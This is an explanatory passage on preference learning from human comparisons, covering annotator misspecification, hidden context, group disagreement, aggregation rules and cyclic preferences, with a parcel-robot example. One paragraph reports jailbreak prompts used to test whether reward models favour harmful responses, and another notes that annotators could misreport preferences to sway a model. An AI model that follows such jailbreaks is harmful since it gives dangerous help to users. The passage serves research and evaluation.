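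The order of the runs matters too, because learners usually improve during training. If the judge always sees clumsy runs first and skilful runs later, we can't tell whether her standards rose or the runs got better. A practitioner can mix old and new runs in random order and repeat the same few pairs throughout. To measure the effect found in the dog experiment, a study could show poor runs to half of the judges and good runs to the other half, then ask both groups the same questions. A difference between the groups would show that comparisons depend on what people have just seen.

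A practitioner can also use the answers already collected to test whether the target has changed, by fitting one target to the early answers and another to the late ones, with some of each held out. If the early target predicts the held-out late answers as well as the late target does, pooling the early and late answers is probably safe. If it does much worse, the practitioner needs to find out what changed before giving recent answers more weight. Asking some of the questions in a second wording helps to show whether the judge's target has changed or the judge is reading the question differently.

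None of these checks measures λ, because a misinformed judge can still be perfectly consistent. To measure λ, the practitioner can ask questions with known answers, such as a choice between a run that delivers the parcel and one that drops it. The practitioner can also give the judge the missing information, such as the robot's braking distance, and repeat the questions that depend on it.

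## What happens when the judgements come from several goals or several people?

Suppose two judges train the parcel robot. One has a target speed of 1 and the other a target speed of 3. Both judge by distance, with σ = 1 in the probit rule, and they answer equally often. The answers aren't labelled by judge, so the learner fits one target speed to all of them.

| Choice | Judge with target 1 | Judge with target 3 | Both together |
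|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 1 over speed 2 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| Speed 2 over speed 3 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| Speed 1 over speed 3 | 98% | 2% | 50% |

We can score each candidate target by its *cross-entropy*, the average negative log probability that it assigns to the answers. Summed over the three pairs, the cross-entropy is 3.92 for either judge's own target, because each assigns very low probability to the other judge's answers. A target of 2 scores 2.71. The best targets, 1.75 and 2.25, both score 2.55, so the learner picks a speed that neither judge wants.

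Collecting more answers makes the learner more confident in this result. After ten evenly split answers to each pair, the data make 1.75 about 850,000 times as probable as 1. The only sign of a problem is the poor fit, since predicting 50 per cent for every pair would score 2.08. If the learner can also adjust σ, it raises σ without limit, so its predictions approach 50 per cent for every pair and it learns nothing about the target.

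A target that chooses its speed at random fits better. If it drives at speed 1 half the time and speed 3 the other half, its expected distance from each of the three speeds is 1, so it predicts every pooled rate exactly. A robot that copied it would please each judge half the time. But the learner would still attribute the answers to one indifferent judge instead of two who disagree.

Dumoulin and colleagues call a mismatch between the annotators' behaviour and the learner's model of it *annotator misspecification*. They simulated it with two coffee drinkers, one who liked iced coffee and gave 40 per cent of the answers, and one who liked hot coffee and gave the rest. A learner that assumed a single annotator served lukewarm coffee, which neither of them enjoyed. The same failure occurred when their language model wrote medium-length sentences for judges who liked either short or long ones.

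### When the middle is a good compromise

Whether speed 2 is a bad choice for two people who want speeds 1 and 3 depends on how fast their dissatisfaction grows with the gap from their targets. The table compares a robot that always drives at speed 2 with one that drives at speed 1 half the time and speed 3 the other half. The last column is calculated by applying the Bradley–Terry rule to each person's losses and averaging the two results.

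| Cost of a gap of 1 and of 2 | Cost to each judge of always driving at 2 | Average cost to each judge of mixing 1 and 3 | Pooled choice of speed 2 over speed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 61% |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 38% |

Both judges are better off with speed 2 if a large gap is much worse than a small one, but with the mixture if all gaps are equally bad, as they might be if one judge wanted iced coffee and the other wanted hot. In these symmetrical cases, the pooled answers favour speed 2 exactly when it is the better compromise. In less symmetrical groups, they can favour an option that is worse on average.

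### A fitted score ranks by average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a single score measures when the learner lacks some of the information that influenced the answers. They call this information *hidden context*, and it may be who the judge is, which goal she was asked to consider, or even the day of the week.

Suppose the learner fits a score r to each option with the Bradley–Terry rule, and every pair of options appears equally often. At the best fit, no change to a single score can improve the match with the answers. For option *a*, this condition is

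$$\sum_{c\neq a}\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(c)}}=\sum_{c\neq a}P(a\succ c)$$

The left-hand side is the number of wins that the scores predict for *a* if it meets every other option once. The right-hand side is the number it actually gets on average. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the fitted scores must rank the options by their average win rate. Voting theorists call this ranking method the *Borda count*.

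A win rate is a poor measure of how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Suppose 80 per cent of its users come from high-income families and lose 1 point if it tells them about a grant for low-income students, while the other 20 per cent gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 points on average, but it wins only 20 per cent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. But counting wins has the advantage of stopping a small group with extreme preferences from deciding everything.

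The problem can also occur when no majority outvotes a minority. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example in which three equally large groups judge summaries of three lengths. The table shows how much each group values each length, and how often each length wins against the other two if everyone follows the Bradley–Terry rule.

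| Summary | Group that wants long | Group that wants short | Group that slightly prefers medium | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest win rate. Their lead in win rate is tiny, but a policy that always chose the length with the highest win rate would write only medium summaries. Direct preference optimization, with β = 1 and a starting model that uses each length equally often, would produce a policy that writes medium summaries 34 per cent of the time, while the best policy for average reward would write them 26 per cent of the time.

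Except with some unusual distributions, the two rankings agree if the judges' departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option. This condition is plausible when the departures are careless mistakes. It fails for opposing groups, who disagree strongly about long and short summaries and less about medium ones.

Win rates also depend on which alternatives people see. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally large groups and three responses, with average rewards of 4.5, 5 and 4. When the third response makes up 2 per cent of the alternatives, the fitted score ranks the second response highest. At 4 per cent, it ranks the first response above the second. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and the ranking would change even with unlimited data.

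To see how often this could happen with real opinions, they analysed 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Showing some answers more often than others could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23 per cent of the comparisons from some answers to others was enough. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward, but the next-lowest likelihood had the highest win rate, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group. These results depend on rewards that the researchers inferred from each group's answers, because respondents were never asked to compare two options.

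Judges who understand the rule can exploit it by misreporting their preferences. Suppose three judges rank the speeds 3, 2, 1 and two judges rank them 2, 3, 1. Speed 3 wins 80 per cent of its comparisons and speed 2 wins 70 per cent. If the two judges falsely claim to rank speed 3 last, its win rate falls to 60 per cent and speed 2 comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who want to influence a model have an incentive to do the same.

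### A spread of scores instead of one

A learner can look for hidden disagreement by giving each option a range of scores. In the simpler version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, each response has an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability of preferring *a* to *b* is

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

Their other version gives each response a probability for each of several possible scores. Neither version needs to know who gave which answer.

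They tested both versions on a public collection of chatbot conversations in which people had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The learner's data did not show which criterion people had used. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses; the rest came from hidden context. In the simpler version, this share was 89 per cent for the helpfulness judgements, 77 per cent for the harmlessness judgements and 53 per cent for both together. In the other version, the shares were 63, 53 and 41 per cent. The measured size of the disagreement therefore depends heavily on the model, but both versions detected the mix of two goals in the combined data.

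The spread can also make a chatbot safer. The researchers used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, to test how often the learned score favoured a harmful response over a safe one. They also tested how often the score matched people's judgements of which of two responses to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

| What the learner used | Harmful response preferred | Agreement on helpfulness |
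|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness answers only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness answers only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per response | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of a range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, lowest 1 per cent of that range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range for each response did not help when the learner used the average of that range. Results improved when it judged each response by the low end instead, which penalises responses that one goal favours and the other opposes. This caution can also suppress something a minority badly needs, such as the information about the grant.

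The method would not detect the conflict between the two judges in the corridor. Their pooled rates are all 50 per cent, so all the speeds get the same average score, and the formula then gives 50 per cent whatever the spreads are. The method treats the scores of two options as independent, but a person who likes speed 1 is especially likely to dislike speed 3.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, skip the scores and train a language model to predict what share of a population would prefer each of two responses. If the model predicts a share p and one person's answer is y, which is 1 or 0, it receives

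$$1-(p-y)^2$$

Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer the second response. Predicting 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, while predicting 1 scores 0.70, so the model does best by predicting the true share. It can learn from a single answer per question.

In the main test, a model with 9 billion parameters matched the majority choice 87.1 per cent of the time after this training, compared with 77.7 per cent when it stated its confidence beforehand. Its typical error in predicting the share fell from 35 percentage points to about 28. Some of that error is noise, because each true share was estimated from ten answers. But a much simpler correction, rescaling the original model's probabilities by a single number, reduced the error to 29 points.

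The answers in this test came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas. Li and colleagues used it because most existing datasets have too few human raters per question to estimate a share reliably. This shortage of raters also makes it hard to say how much human annotators disagree, and personas may not disagree in the way that people do.

### What anonymous answers cannot show

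Suppose a group of judges picks run A over run B 60 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, either of two populations could produce this result. In the first, everyone mildly prefers A, by a score difference of 0.41. In the second, 68 per cent prefer A by 2 and 32 per cent prefer B by 5.7. On average, A scores 0.41 higher in the first population, but B scores 0.46 higher in the second.

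Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no learner can always use comparisons of this kind to recover the ranking by average reward. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any preference model in which probabilities change smoothly with rewards. The result holds even with unlimited answers, as long as the learner doesn't know who gave them.

Anonymous answers may also fail to show what the groups want, because a ranking and its reverse cancel out when equal numbers of judges hold them. If half the judges rank the speeds 1, 2, 3 and the other half rank them 3, 2, 1, every pooled rate is 50 per cent. The rates are the same if half rank them 2, 1, 3 and half rank them 3, 1, 2. Speed 2 is nobody's favourite in the first population, but it is the favourite of half the judges in the second.

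Asking people to choose the best of all three speeds separates these populations. In the first, speeds 1 and 3 each get half the votes, and in the second, speeds 2 and 3 do. Myers and colleagues (2021) made a similar change in robotics by asking people to rank several trajectories instead of comparing two. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for three-way comparisons when a language model learns from groups with unknown preferences.

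Designers can sometimes separate groups without knowing who made each comparison. Three options give only three win rates, which are too few to determine the five unknowns for two groups (two score differences for each group, and the size of one group). With five options there are ten win rates and nine unknowns, so there may be enough information. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers this way by training two copies of the model together, with slightly different starting values, and assuming that each answer came from one copy or the other. The same approach failed on the language task, and it requires the designer to know the number of groups in advance.

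### What two answers from one person add

A learner can do much better if it knows which answers came from the same person, even without names or personal details. Suppose each judge compares runs A and B twice. In the population where everyone mildly prefers A, a judge's two answers agree 52 per cent of the time, the same rate as answers from two different people. In the divided population, a judge's two answers agree 86 per cent of the time, but answers from two different people still agree only 52 per cent of the time. The learner can infer from this gap that the judges have consistent preferences that conflict.

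Shirali and colleagues use such linked answers to correct direct preference optimization, without anyone having to answer the same question twice. A network first learns how likely one person is to give any two answers. From this, the learner estimates how much score differences vary between people, and adjusts the probabilities it uses in training. In a simulation with three groups spread along a line, the ordinary method favoured responses in the middle, while the corrected one favoured those near the two outer groups, where the average reward was higher.

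The correction is approximate and works best when groups do not differ too much. In the divided population above, the variance of the score differences is about 13, but the formula would estimate it as about 3 even if the learner knew the correct average difference.

With an answer from every group to every question, the learner can find the best policy for average reward exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the odds that all groups choose A instead of all choosing B are

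$$\frac{P(\text{all choose }A)}{P(\text{all choose }B)}=\prod_u e^{r_u(A)-r_u(B)}=e^{\sum_u \left(r_u(A)-r_u(B)\right)}$$

Here r_u is the reward function of group *u*. The sum in the exponent is the average difference in reward multiplied by the number of groups. A learner that trains only on unanimous answers and accounts for the number of groups therefore finds the right policy.

This wastes a lot of data. If two groups have score differences of 5 in opposite directions, they agree on only 1.3 per cent of occasions. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any method that trains the policy directly on such answers must discard the disagreements to find the best policy. They suggest instead learning a reward function for each group, averaging these functions, and using the average to relabel the data. This uses every answer, but the designer has to train and store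 a model for each group.

The researchers tried the unanimous-answer method on real chatbot prompts with three invented groups, who liked long, short and medium-length text. A reward model's agreement with the average reward rose from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent, and a directly trained policy's from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. To collect the data, they sampled the groups' answers to each question until all three agreed. Programmed judges can do this easily, but real people would be slow to answer the same question repeatedly and might remember their earlier answers.

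### Learning a target for each group or person

A common way to separate groups is *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between two steps. It first estimates which group each person belongs to, using the current guess of each group's target. It then refits each group's target, giving more weight to the people who probably belong to that group.

In the corridor example, the learner might start with targets of 1.5 and 2.5. A judge prefers speed 1 to speed 2, speed 2 to speed 3, and speed 1 to speed 3. These answers have a probability of 0.354 under the first target and 0.013 under the second. If the groups are equally large, the probability that she belongs to the first group is 97 per cent. Her answers then count almost fully towards the first target, and the answers of similar judges move it towards 1. With only her first answer, the probability would be 76 per cent, so the learner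 would separate the groups more slowly and less reliably.

Recent methods apply the same two steps to language models and train a policy for each group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the result as a committee of policies and notes that the designer still needs a rule for choosing between them. Shirali and colleagues object that this approach is complex, lacks guarantees, and requires further assumptions to identify the groups.

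One such assumption is about why people disagree. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use expectation-maximisation to find careless users of a chatbot. Each user compares responses from two models, one of which is usually better. If a fully attentive user would pick the better model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

$$\frac12+\eta\left(\mu-\frac12\right)$$

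A rate of 60 per cent could come from a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6, or from a mostly careless one with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. The designer cannot tell which from the answers alone, and so needs outside information about μ. Cai and Li's theory assumes that μ is known and the same for everyone.

That assumption could make the filter remove users with minority preferences. A user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would pick the better model less than half the time. No η between 0 and 1 gives that rate when μ is above one half, so the closest fit is η = 0, and the learner would discard her answers as careless. Before filtering, a designer could check whether her answers follow a pattern, such as a consistent preference for shorter responses.

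A learner can describe each person by a few numbers instead of sorting people into groups. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer these numbers, called a *latent variable*, and give them to both the reward model and the policy. The same model can then recommend speed 1 for one person and speed 3 for another. For the corridor, one number per judge would be enough, such as the judge's target speed. What the model has learned from other people helps it interpret a new person's answers, but it still needs some answers from her.

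Chen's *PAL* gives these numbers a geometric meaning by describing each user with an ideal point. The model builds this point by blending a few prototype points that all users share, so for a new user it only has to learn the proportions. Two prototypes at speeds 1 and 3 could represent every target in between, but not the judge who dislikes the middle speed.

Personal models work best when each person can have her own policy. A chatbot can give two users different answers to the same question. But the parcel robot has only one speed at a time, and if both judges are in the corridor, knowing their targets doesn't settle how fast it should go. Shirali and colleagues mention that a single policy may also make sense when the system doesn't know who is using it, or when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than what each user likes.

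### Whose target should the policy serve?

The simplest rule is to maximise the average reward. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proposed a different rule for language models, which protects the group that does worst. Their method learns a reward function for each group and chooses the policy with the highest minimum group reward. Suppose the chatbot in the grant example must treat every student alike. If leaving the grant out is worth 0 to both groups, the chatbot leaves it out under this rule, because mentioning it would lower the high-income group's reward to −1. If leaving it out is instead worth −20 to the low-income group, the chatbot mentions the grant, because this raises the lowest group reward from −20 to −1.

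But comparisons do not show who is worst off. Suppose speeds 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, −1 and −2 to the first judge, and −2, −1 and 0 to the second. Always driving at speed 2 gives each judge −1, and no policy can give both of them more. Adding 10 to all of the first judge's rewards changes none of her answers, because they depend only on differences between rewards. But the second judge now gets less than the first whatever the robot does, so under the rule only the second judge's rewards matter, and the robot drives at speed 3.

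Shirali and colleagues therefore rule out maximising the lowest reward. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the answers. For example, adding 10 to one judge's rewards raises every speed's average by the same amount, so the order of the speeds does not change. A designer who wants to protect the worst-off group needs another way to fix each group's zero point, such as measuring how much the group loses compared with its favourite option. This assumes that everyone's favourite is equally good for them, which we cannot confirm from comparisons.

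Averaging the fitted rewards is not neutral either, because equal weights can give more influence to people who answer carefully. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a judge who answers more consistently gets larger fitted differences in reward. If the first judge's differences double, her rewards become 0, −2 and −4, and speed 1 has the best average. She may care twice as much, or she may just have been less tired.

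*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the groups' preferences as separate objectives and looks for policies that are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy is better for one group without being worse for another. For the two judges whose rewards fall by 1 for each unit of speed away from their targets, all three speeds meet this condition. If each judge's reward instead falls by 1 for any departure, whatever its size, always driving at speed 2 doesn't meet it, because mixing speeds 1 and 3 is better for both. Ruling out policies that aren't Pareto-optimal requires no comparison between people, but it often leaves many policies to choose from.

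Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question. For example, a hospital might give patients more weight than staff because a patient cannot easily get out of the robot's way. Shirali and colleagues also warn against treating the trained policy as a statement of what the population values. For the same reason, reporting a fitted speed of 1.75 as what the hospital's judges want would be misleading, since none of them wants that speed.

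### One judge with several goals

A single person can face the same conflict. Suppose a judge wants deliveries to be both fast and smooth but has no fixed rule for trading speed against smoothness. She compares three runs.

| Run | Delivery time | Jolts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 seconds | 2 |
| B | 70 seconds | 3 |
| C | 50 seconds | 4 |

Run A is better than run B on both goals, so she prefers A. Run C is faster than the other two but less smooth. If she prefers one run to another only when it is better on every goal, she has no preference between C and A or between C and B, so her preferences are *incomplete*.

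The economists Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) developed this rule for choices that involve chance. A person has a set U of utility functions, each of which gives every outcome a number, and she considers A at least as good as B when

$$\mathbb{E}_A[u]\ge\mathbb{E}_B[u]\quad\text{for every }u\in U$$

If U contains only one function, this is ordinary expected utility, and she can compare any two options. With more functions, she can leave some pairs unranked and still be consistent about the rest.

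Having no preference between two runs is different from considering them equally good. If she considered A and C equally good, making C one second faster would make her prefer it. But she still has no preference after that change, because C still has more jolts than A. No single score can represent this, because C would need the same score as both A and B, although A must score higher than B. Measuring closeness to one target has the same problem, since it gives each run a single distance.

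A comparison task usually makes her choose anyway. Suppose she always picks A over B, and otherwise chooses by speed half the time and by smoothness half the time. She then picks C half the time against A and half the time against B. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives A, C and B scores of about 0.76, 0 and −0.76. It predicts that she prefers A to C 68 per cent of the time, although she chose each equally often. The learner has again ranked the runs by average win rate, because its data don't include the goal behind each answer.

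A designer can avoid this by asking about speed and smoothness separately and keeping the answers separate, as the researchers did for helpfulness and harmlessness in the chatbot data. The designer could also let her answer "neither", if the form distinguishes "equally good" from "I can't say". The learner could then rule out run B, which is worse than A on both goals, and leave the choice between A and C to someone who can decide how many jolts are acceptable to save ten seconds.

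## What can be learnt when preferences run in circles?

Suppose a hospital films the parcel robot crossing a crowded lobby in three ways, A, B and C, and asks its staff to compare the films in pairs. They pick A over B 70 per cent of the time, B over C 60 per cent, and C over A 80 per cent. These preferences are *cyclic* because a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

No target policy can account for them. If the staff preferred whichever crossing was closer to one target, the distances would have to satisfy

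$$d(A)<d(B)<d(C)<d(A)$$

This is impossible, because no number is smaller than itself. Reward, regret and probability under a target have the same problem, because each gives a crossing one number regardless of what the other film shows, and such numbers always form a ranking. Adding random error does not solve it, because the better-scoring option is still chosen more than half the time under both the Bradley–Terry and probit rules.

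Under the Bradley–Terry rule, odds of 7 to 3 for A over B and 3 to 2 for B over C imply odds of 7 to 2 for A over C, so the staff should pick A over C 78 per cent of the time, but they do so only 20 per cent of the time. A learner that fits the rule anyway gives C a score of 0.41 and A and B scores of 0, because C has the highest average win rate. It predicts that C beats B 60 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 40 per cent. A robot that maximised this score would always use C, although most of the staff prefer B to C.

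### Circles from consistent people

A group that decides by majority vote can have cyclic preferences even if each member has an ordinary ranking. Suppose a nurse ranks the crossings A, B, C, a porter ranks them B, C, A, and a patient ranks them C, A, B. The nurse and the patient prefer A to B, the nurse and the porter prefer B to C, and the porter and the patient prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

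Suppose each judge's preferences are consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Any two majorities share at least one judge. A judge who prefers A to B and B to C ranks C last, and by the same argument some judge ranks A last and another ranks B last. Three speeds can't form such a cycle if each judge has a target speed and prefers whichever option is closer to it, because no judge would rank the middle speed last. Cycles are possible when behaviours differ in two or more features.

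One person can produce the same pattern over time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine an adviser who meets a student three times a week, always at the nearer of two venues. She teaches in a different building each day, so her rankings by distance are A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many weeks, she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Every choice fits the distance model, but the target changes with the building. A learner given her building each day could predict all her choices.

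There is a limit to what such mixtures can explain. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a circle, so if every answer reflects some ranking, the rates satisfy

$$P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ C)+P(C\succ A)\le 2$$

The adviser's rates add up to exactly 2, but the hospital's add up to 2.1, which varying rankings cannot fully explain. If the staff make no slips, at least one in ten must personally prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For example, out of 100 people, 20 could rank the crossings A, B, C, 30 could rank them B, C, A, 40 could rank them C, A, B, and the other 10 could have circular preferences.

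Answers can break this limit even when the majorities form a normal ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues describe another adviser who picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent and A over C 70 per cent. The rates for A over B, B over C and C over A are therefore 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which also add up to 2.1. With the same first two rates, an adviser who always chose the nearer venue would have to pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time.

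### Tversky's gamblers

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a reasonable-looking rule that can make one person's preferences circular. An employer considers intelligence more important than experience, but doesn't trust small differences in test scores. If two applicants' scores are within three points of each other, he picks the more experienced applicant. Otherwise, he picks the more intelligent one.

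A judge of robots might use a similar rule. Suppose she prefers faster deliveries, but when two times differ by five seconds or less, she chooses the run with fewer jolts. One run takes 50 seconds with three jolts, another takes 54 seconds with two, and a third takes 58 seconds with one. She prefers the 58-second run to the 54-second run, and the 54-second run to the 50-second run. But she prefers the 50-second run to the 58-second run, because eight seconds is too much to ignore.

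Tversky tested this idea with five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4. He showed the prizes as numbers and the probabilities as shaded parts of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to see. He expected people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were similar and the higher probability of winning when they were very different.

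Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose preferences seemed likely to run in circles. Each then compared every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One student picked the larger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of choices between neighbouring gambles, but picked the safest gamble over the one with the largest prize 85 per cent of the time. Six students' majority choices formed a circle somewhere, and Tversky reported statistically significant violations of consistency for five. When he explained consistency to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences had been consistent.

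### Disputes over the evidence

Regenwetter and colleagues object that Tversky tested the wrong thing. He asked whether each student's majority choices formed a ranking, but the adviser example shows that they may not, even if each individual choice is consistent. Iverson and Falmagne had also shown in 1985 that only one of Tversky's violations was significant under the correct statistical test.

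Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested the limit of 2 on all sets of three gambles at once. Six of Tversky's eight students had rates that broke the limit on at least one set, but only one student broke it significantly, and another was borderline. The same test on 107 sets of answers pooled across participants found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. The researchers also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles. One student violated the limit significantly, on two of the sets. *Risky decision making* likewise reports that recent attempts to replicate Tversky's study did not reproduce his pattern of circular choices.

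These results do not show that people have consistent preferences. A judge with a fixed circular preference who answers against it a third of the time picks each option over the next two-thirds of the time, so her rates add up to 2 and she passes the test. In simulations by Regenwetter and colleagues, the test detected 77 per cent of violations, but the violations came from randomly chosen patterns of answers, and many were presumably far beyond the limit. The hospital's cycle would be much harder to detect. With 20 answers per pair, a test of those three rates would detect it only about one time in seven. Detecting it four times in five would require nearly 400 answers per pair.

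*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) points out that the approach assumes people sample a new preference at random for each choice. If a person keeps the same ranking for a while and then changes it, her answers within one session are linked, and overall choice rates don't capture this link. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor fitted a Tversky-type model to six replications and found that many people's majority choices formed the predicted circles. Regenwetter and colleagues could accept this and still say that those people were switching between consistent rankings.

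The best evidence for individual cycles comes from gambles designed to produce them. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) uses sets of three lotteries in which the first is likely to pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. For example, suppose lottery X pays 2, 4 or 9 dollars with equal probability, Y pays 1, 6 or 8, and Z pays 3, 5 or 7. Each pays 5 dollars on average, but X has a 5/9 chance of paying more than Y, as does Y against Z and Z against X. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Butler and Pogrebna used different lotteries and found that cycles could be the most common pattern of preference, even after they considered whether consistent preferences with random variation could explain the choices.

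The paradox also applies to comparisons between policies. Three robots could earn rewards with the same values and odds as the dollar payouts of X, Y and Z. A judge who always picks the run with the higher reward is consistent, but each robot beats the next, and the third beats the first, in 5/9 of comparisons. A developer who finds a cycle between policies should therefore check whether it also occurs between individual runs before concluding that no reward function fits.

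### When a language model is the judge

Developers often use a language model as the judge, and some of these judges also produce cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cycles in all four settings tested when GPT-4-Turbo compared the outputs of other models. They were generally more common when the compared models were closer in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo was less consistent, and the quality gap had little effect on its consistency. According to the paper, this weaker judge cannot tell the outputs apart, so its answers mostly reflect bias. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier researchers tried six prompt templates, with only limited improvements.

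Both judges are old models, and newer ones may be more consistent. These measurements also don't show how often people's judgements of text are circular. They still matter for training, because a learner that uses a model's answers as data will treat the cycles as preferences to satisfy, even if no person shares them.

### How much of a pattern is circular?

A learner can measure how far a set of comparisons departs from a ranking. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) does this by splitting the comparisons into a part that scores can explain and a remainder. For the lobby crossings, we start with the *margin* of each preference, the amount by which it exceeds one half. The method then finds the scores whose differences match the margins with the smallest sum of squared errors.

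When every pair counts equally, an option's score is its total margin against the others divided by the number of options. C beats A by 0.3 and loses to B by 0.1, so its score is 0.2/3, or about 0.067. A and B each score about −0.033. The differences between these scores are the consistent part of the margins, and the rest is circular.

| Preference | Margin | Consistent part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
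| A over B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B over C | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| C over A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sum of squares | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The circular part is the same for each preference, because it flows evenly round the loop. It accounts for 0.12 of the total 0.14, or about 86 per cent. Any set of scores could capture only the rest, which favours C, as the Bradley–Terry fit did.

With more options, the method separates cycles among three options from longer cycles that the comparisons don't divide into triangles. If the staff compared four crossings only as A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, a cycle through all four would be of the longer kind, which the paper calls *harmonic*. Asking people to compare A with C as well would divide the loop into two triangles and show where the circularity lies.

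A small circular part doesn't prove that a cycle exists. If a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and picks A over B and B over C 80 per cent of the time each, the judge picks A over C 94 per cent of the time. About 2 per cent of the squared margins is circular in this case, because probabilities cannot rise above 1. Using log-odds instead of margins reduces this to zero. For the lobby crossings, the circular share is 83 per cent with log-odds, so the conclusion hardly changes.

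A large circular share can also come from noise. If judges answer at random, the share averages about one-third for three options and 80 per cent for ten, because ten options form 45 pairs but their scores have only nine independent differences. A designer should therefore compare the measured share with the average that random answers would give for the same number of options.

### A mixture that nothing beats

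If every crossing loses to another one, the robot can still avoid losing on average by mixing them. A *minimax winner* is a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. For the lobby, let the robot use A, B and C with probabilities *p*. For A to tie with the mixture, its margin over B must cancel its deficit against C. For B to tie, its margin over C must cancel its deficit against A:

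$$0.2\,p_B-0.3\,p_C=0\qquad\qquad 0.1\,p_C-0.2\,p_A=0$$

So B must be 1.5 times as frequent as C, and C twice as frequent as A, which gives probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. We can check the win rate of each crossing against this mixture:

$$\begin{aligned}
A:&\quad \tfrac16(0.5)+\tfrac12(0.7)+\tfrac13(0.2)=0.5\\
B:&\quad \tfrac16(0.3)+\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac13(0.6)=0.5\\
C:&\quad \tfrac16(0.8)+\tfrac12(0.4)+\tfrac13(0.5)=0.5
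\end{aligned}$$

Any other mixture of the crossings also ties, because its win rate is an average of these three. By contrast, a robot that always uses C loses to B 60 per cent of the time, and one that splits its crossings evenly among the three loses to C 57 per cent of the time.

Game theorists call this mixture a *Nash equilibrium*. Suppose two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. If both choose the minimax winner, neither can gain by changing. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that a minimax winner exists. If one option beats all the others, the minimax winner always uses that option. There can also be more than one minimax winner, as when judges are evenly split between two options and every mixture of the two qualifies.

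A learner that fits a reward cannot reach the minimax winner for the lobby, a mixture that uses B three times as often as A. A and B have the same fitted score, so if the starting policy uses all three crossings equally often, both RLHF and direct preference optimization give A and B equal probabilities, however strong the penalty. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove more generally in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that these methods can miss the minimax winner.

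### Learning against an opponent

Language models have too many possible responses for anyone to write down and solve such equations. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. They then train a policy to win against an opponent under this model. The choice of opponent matters because if the lobby robot only ever learned to beat its latest version, it would move from C to B, from B to A, and from A back to C.

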